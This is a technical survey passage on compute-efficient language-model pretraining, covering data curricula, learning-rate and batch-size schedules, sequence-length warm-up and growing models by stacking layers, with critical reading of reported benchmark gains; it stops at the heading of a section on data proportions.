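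Starting with simple artificial data has done worse. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) tested training models first on nested brackets, patterns from cellular automata (grids of cells that change by fixed rules), reference text or computer code, and then on natural language. In models of up to 881 million parameters and runs of up to 50 billion tokens, no version beat training on natural language alone with the same total compute. The models forgot what they had learned in the first stage after they switched to natural language.

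The same paper gives a possible reason for earlier reports of success, which is that the gains were sensitive to how researchers set the network's initial weights. When the opening stage was added to the natural-language training instead of replacing part of it, it helped even with better initial weights, but only on small amounts of text, and the gains had disappeared by a billion tokens. An experiment that gives the curriculum extra compute can therefore show a benefit that a developer with a fixed compute budget won't get.

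### Forgetting, and what the end of the run contributes

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data Organization for Enhanced LLM Training*, measured forgetting directly. They sorted text from low to high using scores that other researchers had computed for data selection, such as the educational value of a web page. During a strictly sorted run, they repeatedly tested the model on the lowest-scoring tenth of the text. Its perplexity there fell quickly in the first 30% of training and rose again in the second half, as the model trained on high-scoring documents.

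Their remedy is to sort the documents by score, deal them like cards into a few piles, and train through each pile from low to high, so the model returns to low-scoring text several times without repeating any document. A variant reverses every second pile to avoid sudden jumps from the highest scores to the lowest. Another change is to shuffle documents within small windows of the sorted sequence, because a batch of near-identical scores has too little variety.

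A 160-million-parameter model trained on a billion shuffled tokens of educational web text averaged 37.09 on eight benchmarks, and repeated runs varied by about 0.08. Strict sorting raised the average to 37.61. Adding the small-window shuffling raised it to 38.20, a larger gain than the one from sorting. Two piles scored 38.19, but a hundred piles scored 36.97, slightly worse than not sorting. The best combination, which Dai and colleagues call SAW, reached 38.78. They chose its settings by comparing results on the same benchmarks, so the last few tenths of a point may not be reliable.

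They then used those settings on 50 billion tokens without retuning them, which is a fairer test. SAW beat shuffled training by 2.6 points at 160 million parameters, 2.7 at 470 million, 1.2 at 1 billion and 2.4 at 1.7 billion. On a second corpus the gains were 0.6 to 1.7 points. Unlike the effects that Elgaar and Amiri measured, these gains don't disappear as the model grows, though 1.7 billion parameters is still small. The paper also extrapolates the loss to a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, predicting 2.738 with SAW and 2.762 without. This prediction is little more than a guess, because that model used about 70,000 times the compute of the largest run behind it.

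Most of the benefit may come from where the highest- and lowest-scoring text is placed, rather than from sorting all of it. When Dai and colleagues put the highest-scoring tenth at the end and shuffled the rest, the model scored 37.53, almost the same as with the full sort. When they also put the lowest-scoring tenth first, it scored 38.28, well above the full sort. Putting the lowest-scoring tenth at the end lowered the score to 36.93, below ordinary shuffling.

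## Placing the best data late and matching the learning rate

Many large projects also save their best text for the end, but they don't sort every document by score. They train for a long time on broad web text and then switch to a curated mixture for mid-training. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, list OLMo 2, Phi-4 and LongCat-Flash as examples.

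The learning rate usually decays near the end of training, so a developer who saves the best text for last may use it when each update barely changes the model. The best time to use curated text depends on how the learning rate falls.

### Two staged recipes

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Index-1.9B, a small model that the Chinese video company Bilibili trained on 2.8 trillion tokens. The developers held the learning rate at 5 × 10^−4 for most of the run, then lowered it to 1% of that value over a final phase of 400 billion tokens. Researchers call this kind of schedule warmup-stable-decay, or WSD. The main alternative, the cosine schedule, lowers the rate along a smooth curve through the whole run. Books, encyclopedias, academic papers and similar curated text make up about 10% of the whole mixture, and the developers raised that share substantially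 during Index-1.9B's decay phase.

Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Puro-2B*, publish the mixtures for both phases of a two-billion-parameter model that they trained on consumer graphics cards.

| Type of text | Phase 1 (439 billion tokens) | Phase 2 (938 billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2% | 59.4% |
| Mathematics | 7.2% | 18.3% |
| Chinese | 11.7% | 9.4% |
| Code | 7.9% | 11.5% |
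| Instructions with answers | 0% | 1.3% |

The second phase is about twice as long as the first, whereas mid-training is usually the shorter phase. The developers switched between the phases gradually, reducing the share of phase 1 text linearly over about 44 billion tokens while the share of phase 2 text rose.

Because the mixture changes too, a jump in scores during the last phase may have little to do with timing. Li and colleagues measured the effect of the mixture by training two branches from the same checkpoint for 50,000 steps of learning-rate decay, one with 7% instruction data and the other with none. The instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, from 43.8 to 51.2, and the score on GSM8K from 12.8 to 28.9. It lowered the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, from 63.2 to 57.8. Some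 of the gain probably comes from practice with questions and answers.

### The best text and the smallest updates

In its simplest form, a training step is

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η_t × g_t

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the learning rate and g for the gradient computed from the current batch. The learning rate therefore acts as a weight on the text in that batch. If it falls close to zero by the end, sorting from worst to best gives the best text the least weight.

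The decay can't simply be dropped, because smaller steps at the end of training reduce the effect of random noise in the gradients. Each gradient contains a consistent part, which improves the model, and noise from the particular documents in the batch. *Straight to Zero* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) reports a 60% compute saving from the learning-rate schedule alone when the text is shuffled.

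Luo, Sun and colleagues tested the conflict between placing the best data late and decaying the learning rate, using 1.5-billion-parameter models and 30 billion tokens from DCLM. They sorted the documents by DCLM's quality score and measured loss on a held-out sample of high-quality text. With a constant learning rate, training from worst to best clearly beat shuffling. Most of that advantage disappeared with a WSD schedule, and even more of it disappeared with a cosine schedule. Sorting also helped less as they lengthened the decay from zero to 37% of the run or, in separate tests, lowered the final learning rate.

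The savings Zhang and colleagues measured at a constant learning rate could shrink in the same way. They sorted the data by difficulty rather than quality, but the same problem applies to any ordering that puts useful text last.

Luo, Sun and colleagues also tried Dai and colleagues' method of dealing the sorted text into piles, using three piles. Under a cosine schedule, this worked better than a single sort but worse than shuffling. With a constant learning rate, the single sort was best. The piles move some good text earlier, while the learning rate is still high, which would explain why they improve on a single sort only when the rate decays. Dai and colleagues found gains over shuffling at similar model sizes. Luo, Sun and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the smaller scale and low learning rates of the earlier experiments.

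They propose two remedies. One is to decay the learning rate less. From a peak of 3 × 10^−3, sorted text did best when the rate ended near 1 × 10^−3, instead of the 1 × 10^−5 that suits shuffled text. The other is to keep the rate constant and average the parameters of the last six checkpoints, giving the later ones more weight. Averaging cancels some of the noise without shrinking the updates. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks, first for a single pool of filtered web text and then for a run with a separate mid-training phase. In the second case, "sorted" means sorted within each phase.

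| Order and schedule | Single pool | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, WSD decay | 50.56 | 47.49 |
| Sorted, WSD decay | 50.34 | 47.49 |
| Shuffled, constant rate, averaged | 49.94 | 47.71 |
| Sorted, constant rate, averaged | 50.95 | 48.69 |

Sorting and averaging work better together than either does alone, but in the single pool they gain only 0.39 points over the usual recipe. One small benchmark can account for a difference of that size. The ARC-Challenge scores are consistent with a 299-question version, on which ten answers would change the eight-test average by 0.4 points. The 1.20-point gain with mid-training is more convincing. Sorting only the mid-training text gave no improvement in that setup (47.45), so the earlier phase matters too.

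Combining sorted text, a milder decay and averaging gave the paper's headline result, an improvement of 1.64 points over shuffled text with ordinary decay.

Li and colleagues found a similar interaction without sorting the data. They trained with cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without extra curated text in the last 10% of the run. WSD with the curated text scored highest, at 38.10, while cosine with the curated text scored slightly below cosine without it. They suspect that the model needs time to adapt to the new mixture and that the cosine schedule's learning rate is too low by then. If both schedules end at 10% of the peak, the learning rate averages about 11% of the peak over the last tenth of a cosine run and 55% over a linear WSD decay of the same length. The test is rough because the runs with extra curated text late in training also used more of it overall.

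### Spreading a fixed supply of curated text

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) fixes the amount of curated text and tests when to use it in over 250 experiments. The main model had 630 million parameters and had already trained on 200 billion tokens of DCLM web text. Training then continued for another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% came from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. The rest was more of the old web text, which researchers call replay. The measure of success was the final loss on the mathematical text.

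Suppose the continued training lasts T steps, a fraction α of all its tokens is curated, and the curated text makes up a fraction γ of every batch once it appears. To use exactly the available supply, it has to start at step

T × (1 − α/γ)

With α = 0.1 and γ = 1, the curated phase starts at 0.9T, so purely curated data fills the last 10% of continued training. With γ = 0.5, the phase starts at 0.8T, and a mixture that is half curated data fills the last 20%. Both use the same 2.1 billion curated tokens. The experiments also included a gradual version, in which the curated share rises linearly from zero. A rise to 100% takes twice as long as the purely curated phase to use the same supply, so it also fills the last 20%.

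When the learning rate decayed throughout continued training, the half-and-half approach beat the pure final phase. Kotha and Liang (2026) had earlier reported this surprising benefit of replay, in which keeping some of the old text in the mixture helps a model learn the curated text. But when the learning rate stayed constant and nothing else changed, the ranking reversed and the pure final phase did best. The reversal held at all three curated shares and in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks.

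Simple arithmetic explains much of the reversal. The table shows the average learning rate on the curated tokens, as a share of the peak, assuming that every decay is linear to zero and 10% of the tokens are curated.

| Curated text | Learning rate | Average rate on curated tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pure, last 10% | Decays throughout continued training | 5% |
| Half-and-half, last 20% | Decays throughout continued training | 10% |
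| Pure, last 10% | Decay starts when curated text enters | 50% |
| Pure, last 10% | Decays over the last 40% of the curated phase | 80% |
| Either | Constant | 100% |

Under the long decay, introducing the curated text earlier doubles the learning rate it receives, which outweighs the dilution with old text. Under a constant rate, the curated text gets the full rate wherever it is placed, so introducing it earlier only gives other text more time to interfere. In these experiments, I think replay partly compensates for a learning rate that falls too soon. Even with the best mixture, the long decay gave a higher loss than a decay that began when the curated text was introduced.

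The next experiments varied when the decay begins. In all 19 sweeps, the lowest loss came from keeping the learning rate at its peak when the curated text entered and decaying it only over the last 10–40% of the curated phase. For the 630-million-parameter model, it was best to decay over the last 40% of the phase with a sudden switch and the last 20% with a gradual one. For the mixture-of-experts model, the best shares were 20% and 10%. The gradual phase is twice as long, so each model's best decay takes about the same number of steps with either switch. When a pure final phase fills the last 10% of continued training, a 40% decay covers the last 4% of that training, or about 840 million tokens.

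Lengthening the mixture-of-experts model's continued training or replacing the mathematics with code did not change the preferred shares. They differed between the two models, however, so for a third architecture 10–40% is a range to search.

Their theory, a simplified model of training on noisy quadratic losses, gives a similar picture. The error on features found only in the curated text has two parts. One is what the model has not yet learned, which shrinks as the sum of learning rate times curated share grows. The other is noise left over from earlier steps, which later training on curated text reduces. With a constant rate the sum is the same for every schedule, so only the noise matters, and a pure final phase is best. With a decaying rate and some assumptions about the data, the best schedule begins with old text, passes through a mixture and ends with curated text alone. In the middle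 stage the curated share is proportional to

η^(−2(b−1)/(b+1))

where b is a constant above 1 that depends on the data. If b is 2, the share rises by a factor of about 1.6 each time the learning rate halves.

All these comparisons optimise loss on the curated text. With a constant rate, or a decay matched to the curated phase, the schedules that lowered this loss usually raised the loss on ordinary web text, so a developer who wants a general model has to balance the two. Mixture-of-experts models add another reason to avoid a sudden switch, which caused a sharp spike in how unevenly tokens spread across the subnetworks. A gradual change largely prevented the spike.

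### Finding the best position from an ordinary run

Testing every position for the curated text is too expensive for a large model. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, propose a way to read the best position from a single run on shuffled text. They take the finished model, go back through the training batches in their original order and compute the loss on each:

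L_re(t) = L(B_t; θ_T)

The training re-evaluation curve plots the loss of the final parameters, θ_T, on the batch from each step t, B_t. Since the batches are random samples of the same mixture, they are equally hard on average, so a dip in the curve marks the part of the run that the final model has retained best. Later updates have partly overwritten what the model learned from early batches, and the last batches may have changed the parameters very little if the learning rate was already near zero.

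To test whether good data belongs in the dip in the re-evaluation curve, they trained 610-million-parameter models on 50 billion tokens, 5 billion of which came from a code-rich mixture. For each learning-rate schedule, they trained ten models, each with the code-rich block in a different tenth of the run, and compared their final losses on held-out code-rich text. One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of the steps. Under that schedule, the final loss was lowest when the code-rich block came before the cut, where the re-evaluation curve was lowest. The ordinary training loss kept falling after the cut, so a developer using only that curve would probably have placed the block too late.

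The lowest point also predicted the best tenth when the learning rate decayed linearly to 10% of its peak or to zero. With the decay to zero, the curve turned upward in the final steps, so the ideal position for the best data is slightly before the end.

A developer needs this curve before the run rather than after it. Bergsma and colleagues predict its shape from the settings of AdamW, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step (weight decay) as well as updating it. The final parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, in which update i has the weight

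c_i = η_i × λ × (1 − η_(i+1) × λ) × … × (1 − η_T × λ)

where λ is the weight-decay setting. Recent updates have had less time to shrink, but they may also have started smaller because of the decaying learning rate. The balance depends mainly on a timescale, expressed as a fraction of the run:

τ = B/(η × λ × D)

Here B is the batch size in tokens, η is the peak learning rate and D is the total number of tokens. Index-1.9B used batches of 4 million tokens, a peak learning rate of 5 × 10^−4 and a weight decay of 0.1. Its timescale is about 2.9% of the run, so while the learning rate is constant, an update fades over roughly 80 billion tokens.

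If the learning rate decays in a straight line to zero over the whole run, the formula for c_i gives the largest weight to updates at a distance of √τ from the end. That is the last 10% mark for τ = 0.01 and the last 32% mark for τ = 0.1. The full prediction is

1 − c^p × t^m

where t is the fraction of training completed and p and m are fitted constants. The factor t^m reduces the influence of early updates, because the model has changed a great deal since then, and so moves the predicted dip later.

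Bergsma and colleagues measured 600 such curves, for models from 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. Models with the same timescale and the same number of tokens per parameter had curves of very similar shape, even when one used a thousand times more compute than another. A developer could therefore look for the dip in the curve of a small model with matching settings. They also used the method to choose where to put high-quality data in the continued training of a 3.9-billion-parameter model. Placing the data in the middle of that phase worked better than placing it at the end at all three peak learning rates they tried.

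The curve ranks data positions only within one set of optimizer settings. A deeper dip under different settings does not reliably mean a better model, so the method can't be used to choose the learning-rate schedule. The joint-schedule experiments suggest that the schedule matters at least as much as the position of the data.

### A scaling law with data quality in it

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, bring in a third control, the batch size. Cutting the batch to a quarter gives four times as many updates from the same text, each of them noisier. Their theory concerns a linear regression trained on each example once, in which high-quality data means data with less random error in the answers. After training time t, the error above the unavoidable minimum is roughly

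E(t) ≈ t^(−s) + η × ∫ K(t − u) × σ²(u)/b(u) du

The first term is the signal still to be learned. It falls with more updates, and slowly if s is small, which means a hard problem. The second term adds up the noise from every earlier time u. The noise depends on the quality of the data, σ²(u), divided by the batch size, b(u). The factor K(t − u) gives the share that survives until time t:

K(t − u) = (t − u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β))

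where β describes how quickly the features of the problem fall in importance. Recent noise survives best, so with a constant batch size the cleanest data belongs at the end.

The best combination of data and batch size depends on whether the noise term or the signal term is the bottleneck. If s is greater than 1 − 1/β, the problem is noise-limited, and the batch size should shrink in proportion to the noise variance when clean data arrives. For data with a tenth of the noise variance, a tenth of the batch size gives ten times as many updates with the same noise in each. With this adjustment, the timing of the clean data makes no difference. If s is less than 1 − 1/β, the problem is signal-limited, and the run should make as many updates as possible. The clean data should come last, and the batch size should stay at its minimum for most of the run, then increase at the very end to suppress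 noise.

For very large runs, it matters whether data ordering changes the scaling law's exponent or only its constant. A better constant gives the same multiplier at every scale, while a better exponent gives a multiplier that grows with scale. In this theory, the lowest achievable error falls with the amount of data D as D^(−sβ/(1+sβ)) when the problem is noise-limited and as D^(−s) when it is signal-limited. Neither exponent includes a term for data quality or order.

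The constant can still be worth a lot. Suppose 30% of the data is clean, with a noise variance of 0.1, and the rest has a variance of 1. Shuffled data then has an average variance of 0.73. In the noise-limited case, the best joint schedule does as well as if the variance were

(0.1 × 1)/(0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 1) = 0.27

The error depends on this number divided by D, so using the joint schedule is equivalent to having 0.73/0.27, or 2.7, times as much data at any scale. In the signal-limited case, the leading term does not depend on the noise levels, and the benefit of ordering shrinks as D grows.

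Zhu and colleagues' simulations are no evidence that data order changes the exponent. The three weaker strategies did improve more slowly with extra data, but two of them also held the batch size constant, which is enough on its own to slow the improvement. With the settings of the noise-limited simulation (s = 2 and β = 2), the formula gives an exponent of 0.8 for the best schedule and at most 0.67 for any constant batch size.

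Zhu and colleagues turn the theory into a language-model training recipe called Drop-Stable-Rampup, which cuts the batch size when mid-training begins, holds it low for a while and then raises it. They tested it on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active, which had already been trained on 1.2 trillion tokens. Mid-training used another 108 billion tokens of private data. The cosine and WSD baselines kept a constant batch size.

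| Benchmark | Cosine | WSD | Drop-Stable-Rampup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 | 48.48 | 49.76 | 51.46 |
| MMLU | 65.88 | 66.58 | 67.27 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 62.97 | 65.59 | 69.82 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 33.98 | 36.86 | 39.66 |
| BigCodeBench (programming) | 40.00 | 35.79 | 38.60 |

On public mathematics and code data, the recipe beat the best alternative by 3.27 points with a 600-million-parameter model and by 5.25 points with the 15-billion-parameter design. All the schedules in this second test used the same text in the same order, so the gain comes from matching the batch size and learning rate to the data.

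A smaller experiment supports the explanation. On the mid-training text, cutting the batch size and then raising it scored 49.07, compared with 47.71 for only raising it. On ordinary pretraining text, the cut lowered the score from 33.79 to 33.24. More updates alone don't explain the gain, because a constant small batch gave the most updates of any schedule and scored only 46.94. The recipe used about the same number of operations but took 1.1 to 1.2 times as long to run, because small batches use the hardware less efficiently.

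### From benchmark points to compute

Luo, Sun and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Li and colleagues report gains in accuracy points at a fixed training budget. Converting these gains to compute multipliers requires a curve showing how the baseline's score rises with more training. Converting the losses in the joint-schedule study and the placement tests requires a similar curve, fitted to the baseline's loss on the same curated text.

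For Puro-2B, Luo, Cui and colleagues trained the second phase on shuffled text with several token budgets and fitted a curve of the average score on 15 benchmarks against the total cost of training. They then trained on the same text sorted within each source, as Elgaar and Amiri had suggested, and took the same share of every source at each point in the run.

| Second phase | Average score | Cost multiplier |
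|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, learning rate decays | 55.99 | baseline |
| Sorted, learning rate decays | 57.17 | 1.65x |
| Sorted, decay then constant rate, six checkpoints averaged | 57.81 | 2.40x |

The multipliers compare dollars rather than FLOPs, but the hardware is the same, so multipliers based on FLOPs should be similar. The multipliers are uncertain, however. The final run cost $6,890, and a multiplier of 2.40x implies that the shuffled recipe would need about $16,500 to match it. No shuffled run came near that cost, so the estimate relies on extrapolating the shuffled recipe's curve of score against cost. That curve is also very flat. Raising the shuffled budget from $4,370 to $6,890 improved the average by less than half a point, from 55.54 to 55.99. Only 0.64 points separate the 1.65x and 2.40x results, so an error of that size in a score would change the multiplier by a factor of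 almost 1.5.

The developers also chose the averaged model from several attempts using its benchmark results. Another averaged version, which left the decay slightly earlier, scored 56.80, below the sorted run without averaging. The 1.65x figure depends less on this choice, but it is higher than would be expected from the earlier experiments by Luo, Sun and colleagues, where sorted text gained almost nothing under a full decay.

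Contamination may account for some of the difference. Luo, Cui and colleagues acknowledge that text late in the sorted run may include benchmark questions, which would raise the sorted models' scores without making them more capable. They think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the averaged model kept its lead over the shuffled one after both were fine-tuned in the same way. I find this only partly reassuring, since fine-tuning may not erase memorised answers. The two models also ended pretraining with different learning-rate schedules, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that the schedule can itself change scores after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the sorted and shuffled models that shared the same decay would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the order.

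## Starting with short sequences or a smaller model

The methods so far are meant to get more learning out of each training step. A developer can also reduce the compute used by some of the steps, by starting with short sequences or a small network and moving to full size later. This can save compute overall even if the model learns no more than usual from each token, provided the final model is just as good.

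### How much of the compute goes to attention

In each layer of a transformer, a token draws information from earlier tokens in the same sequence. This operation is called attention, and the context window is how far back it can reach. The estimate C ≈ 6ND leaves attention out, because it counts only the operations that involve parameters. Comparing a token with one earlier token and drawing on it takes about 4d operations per layer, where d is the network's width (how many numbers represent each token). In a sequence of s tokens, a token has s/2 tokens before it on average. Training takes three times as many operations as prediction alone, so for each token

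operations ≈ 6N + 6 × L × d × s

where L is the number of layers. Only the second term depends on the sequence length. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SkyLadder*, trained the first three models in this table, and the fourth is Llama 3.1 405B. The last three columns give attention's share of training compute at each sequence length.

| Parameters | Layers | Width | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 32,768 tokens |
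|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 million | 12 | 768 | 14% | 39% | 72% |
| 1.1 billion | 22 | 2,048 | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 3 billion | 28 | 3,072 | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| 405 billion | 126 | 16,384 | 1% | 4% | 14% |

Each percentage is the most compute that more efficient attention could save. For the largest model at 8,192 tokens, eliminating attention compute entirely would give a multiplier of only 1.04x. Attention's share falls with model size because the number of parameters grows with the square of the width, while attention compute grows only in proportion to the width. Some newer designs reduce the maximum saving further, such as the model in *InfiX-V1*, which has layers that attend only to nearby earlier tokens.

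Training time is not always proportional to the operation count. In *Dataset Decomposition* (2024), a team at Apple timed training steps on the same number of tokens, cut into sequences of either 64 or 8,192 tokens. Steps with the long sequences took 35% more time for a 1-billion-parameter model, 88% more for a 3-billion one and 23% more for a 7-billion one. The increase was largest for the 3-billion model because the fast attention software handles the dimensions of its attention layers badly.

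### Widening the window during the run

The simplest schedule is a length warm-up. *The Stability-Efficiency Dilemma* (2021) sets the sequence length at step t to

start + (end − start) × min(t/T, 1)

so it grows in a straight line for T steps and then stays at full length. The original purpose was partly to prevent instability, since long sequences early in training can make the updates erratic. In tests on small GPT models, it was generally best to start as short as possible.

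SkyLadder gets a similar effect without cutting up the text. It packs documents into sequences of 8,192 tokens as usual, then divides each sequence into blocks and lets a token attend only to earlier tokens in its own block. Blocks start at 32 tokens and grow by one token every eight steps, so they reach full length after about 65,000 of the 100,000 steps. The model trains on the same text in the same order as the baseline.

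Under this schedule the window averages about two-thirds of its final length, which removes about a third of the attention operations. By the formula above, a 1-billion-parameter model should save about 8% of its FLOPs with a final window of 8,192 tokens and 19% with one of 32,768. Zhu, Liu and colleagues measured training time savings of 13% and 22%, which are speedups of 1.15x and 1.29x. The time savings are probably larger than the FLOP savings because attention uses the chips less efficiently than the rest of the network.

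The models also learned more from each token. The table shows losses on 8,192-token sequences for the 120-million-parameter model. The constant-window baseline was trained on twice as much text.

| Widening window | Loss | Constant window | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 billion tokens | 2.698 | 25 billion tokens | 2.700 |
| 25 billion tokens | 2.617 | 50 billion tokens | 2.616 |
| 50 billion tokens | 2.556 | 100 billion tokens | 2.549 |

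This apparent twofold saving in tokens, which doesn't count the steps that use less compute, is relative to a weak baseline, whose tokens can attend to unrelated documents in the same sequence. Many developers now block this with a mask, and they should expect a much smaller saving. On a cleaned web corpus, the mask alone raised a 1-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score from 52.5 to 54.3, and adding the schedule raised it to 54.8. On noisier text, the schedule added 1.9 points to the masked baseline.

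Zhu, Liu and colleagues also tested the reverse schedule, which goes from long windows to short ones and then trains at full length for the rest of the run. Without the mask, the reverse schedule scored 52.6, about the same as no schedule, while the forward one scored 55.2. Both schedules used the same mix of window lengths, so the benefit depends on short windows coming first.

### Grouping documents by length

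Dataset decomposition splits each document into pieces whose lengths are powers of two. A document of 1,344 tokens becomes pieces of 1,024, 256 and 64 tokens, and no piece contains text from more than one document. Pieces of the same length go into the same bucket, and each training batch comes from a single bucket. Every batch has the same total number of tokens, so it holds either many short pieces or a few long ones.

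The curriculum consists of the odds of drawing from each bucket. In the Apple team's favoured version, each bucket is twice as likely to be drawn as the next longer one, so short pieces run out first and long ones make up most of the later training. The run goes through this progression eight times, partly so that the model doesn't see long text only when the learning rate is low.

For a 1-billion-parameter model, a training step took 244 milliseconds on average, 1.25 times as fast as the 304 milliseconds for ordinary 8,192-token sequences. After 103 billion tokens, the model trained on ordinary sequences averaged 51.5 on 14 benchmarks. Training on the buckets in random order raised this to 53.8, and the eight-cycle curriculum raised it to 54.4. Most of the improvement therefore came from how the method cuts up and mixes the text. The curriculum mattered more for finding answers among many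 documents, raising that score from 23.0 to 28.0. Training from long sequences to short ones lowered the benchmark average to 50.3.

The largest claim in *Dataset Decomposition* is that a 410-million-parameter model reached the baseline's best accuracy more than six times faster. It needed less than a quarter of the tokens, and its training steps were quicker. The baseline had trained on up to 1.1 trillion tokens, about 2,700 per parameter, and its scores had nearly stopped rising, so a 2.4-point lead at the largest budget translates into a very large reduction in the training needed to reach the same score. The baseline also lacked the mask between documents, which added 0.9 points in the 1-billion-parameter tests.

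Like sorting by difficulty, a length curriculum changes which sources the model sees at each point in training, because books are long and many web pages are short. Zhu, Liu and colleagues attribute their weak result with a single cycle to this change. That run scored 53.9, below their masked baseline at 54.3. The run with eight cycles scored 54.5 and SkyLadder scored 54.8, but the difference between these two is too small to show which method is better.

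### Losing the ability to use long text

A model that trains mostly on short windows may never learn to use long ones. In the SkyLadder experiments, widening the window too slowly left too little training at full length and raised the loss on long sequences. A sudden late switch did far more damage. A model trained with a 4,096-token window for about 97 billion tokens, then a 32,768-token window for the last 3 billion, scored 2.7 on long-text tests, compared with 9.7 for a constant long window and 13.5 for a gradual increase. The learning rate had almost reached its minimum by the time of the switch, which may explain part of the failure.

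Large projects do extend the window late, but with more preparation. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that kept an 8,000-token window through its first two stages, including a trillion tokens of mid-training. Its developers extended the window to 128,000 tokens only in the third stage, and they increased the number of long documents for that stage. A project like this already avoids most of the compute that long attention requires, so the savings measured against a constant 32,768-token window don't apply to it. Starting with an even shorter window could save only a few percent of a large model's compute.

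### Growing the network

Shrinking the network makes early steps cheaper at any sequence length. If a network a fraction r of the final size handles a fraction p of the tokens, the whole run costs

1 − p × (1 − r)

of the usual compute. Using a quarter-size network for half the run would cost 62.5%, a multiplier of 1.6x, if the final model were just as good.

The usual way to grow a smaller model is to add layers. A developer might train a 6-layer network, place three copies of those layers on top to make 24, and continue training. Copying disturbs the network's predictions, so the loss jumps at the transition and takes some training to come back down.

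Shen, Walsh and colleagues (2022), in *Staged Training for Transformer Language Models*, avoided the jump by doubling the depth with layers that initially pass their input through unchanged, so the larger network began with exactly the same loss. They also carried over the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, because resetting them made training unstable. For a 768-million-parameter GPT-2 model, doubling the depth twice saved 30% of the compute when the baseline ran for 5,000 steps, 14.5% at 10,000 and 10.4% (a 1.12x multiplier) at 14,000. The longest baseline run used only about 7 billion tokens, or 10 per parameter, which is half the Chinchilla-optimal ratio.

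Later work found that preserving the loss wasn't essential. *Stacking Your Transformers* (2024) compared four ways of adding parameters and found that simply stacking trained layers worked best, even though it made the loss jump. Adding width instead gave no saving. With stacking, a 7-billion-parameter model needed 194 billion tokens' worth of compute to reach the loss that an ordinary one reached with 300 billion. The reported 54.6% speedup means 1.55x, or 35% less compute.

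This total includes training the small model, which had a quarter of the layers. Its 10 billion training tokens took as much compute as about 2.5 billion on the large model. Using less compute per token early on therefore explains only 7.5 billion of the 106 billion tokens saved. The rest came from the stacked network learning faster than one with random initial weights. Stacking untrained layers did not speed up learning.

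In a 2023 retest, Kaddour and colleagues found that several efficient-training methods lost their advantage, so the researchers also trained a 410-million-parameter model for much longer. The speedup fell from 1.53x at 400 billion tokens to 1.31x at 700 billion. They fitted a curve suggesting that some benefit would remain at 8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as they trained on. Other jobs took over the computers before any of these runs finished its learning-rate decay, so the speedups compare models that were partway through their schedules.

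### Paying for the small model

Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sunk Costs*, worked at a larger scale, growing a mixture-of-experts model from 17 billion to 70 billion parameters with a trillion tokens of data. The grown model was 10.6% more accurate than one trained from scratch with the same additional compute, which excludes the compute used to train the 17-billion-parameter model. In smaller experiments where they fixed the total compute across both stages, growing a model was comparable to training from scratch or slightly better. Growth is a good use for a small model that a laboratory already has, but these results give little reason to train one for that purpose.

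They also found that the best way to copy layers depends on how long the small model has trained. Once it had trained past roughly the Chinchilla-optimal point, duplicating each layer in place beat stacking copies of the whole network. By then the size of the weights rises steadily from the early layers to the late ones, and stacking breaks this pattern by putting a copy of the first layer directly after the last.

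The boldest recent claim comes from Bu (2025), in *Scaling depth capacity via zero/one-layer model expansion*. Training starts with a model that has one transformer layer or none, which is expanded to full depth after 80% of the steps. A 60-layer, 7-billion-parameter GPT-2 model trained this way finished within 0.2% of the loss of a model trained at full depth throughout, with a reported compute saving of about 80%, or 5x. The loss jumped sharply at the expansion, but the small model's training still helped, since a full-size model trained for only the last 20% of the steps did clearly worse.

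The small model's share of the compute depends heavily on the final model's size. Even with no layers, the small model needs parameters to convert tokens to vectors and back. There are 0.15 billion of these in the 7-billion-parameter model, and the compute formula gives a multiplier of 4.6x. In a 124-million-parameter version there are 39 million, nearly a third of the total, and the multiplier drops to 2.2x.

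The 7-billion-parameter run was also short. Its 600,000 steps of about 65,000 tokens each came to 39 billion tokens, fewer than six per parameter, and the grown model trained on only 8 billion of them. OpenWebText has about 9 billion tokens, so the ordinary model trained on the same text roughly four times, which may have made it easier to match. Bu reports savings of 3–5x at 50 to 100 tokens per parameter, but for models of at most 2 billion parameters and on the same small corpus.

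This method also depends on the learning-rate schedule. A GPT-2 model trained with a WSD schedule could grow as late as 80% of the way through training and still catch up, but with a cosine schedule it failed to catch up if it grew halfway through or later. This may be one reason *Stacking Your Transformers*, which used cosine schedules, found that starting from a single layer was worse than training from scratch.

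The largest grown model is the one in *InfiX-V1*, which reached 209 billion parameters, 14 billion of them active, in four growth steps. Its developers measured the saving on smaller models, with finished learning-rate decays and the small model's compute included. They fitted a loss of 2.426 × C^(−0.0597) for training from scratch and 2.394 × C^(−0.0597) for a single increase in depth. The multiplier is therefore

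(2.426/2.394)^(1/0.0597) = 1.25

or 20% less compute. The developers gave both curves the same exponent, so the fit can't reveal whether the saving shrinks in larger runs. In the full-size run they also moved to harder and more varied text with each growth step. The model's reported eightfold lead in "intelligence per compute" is over other developers' models, so it reflects differences in data and design as well as growth.

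## Choosing the proportions of data sources

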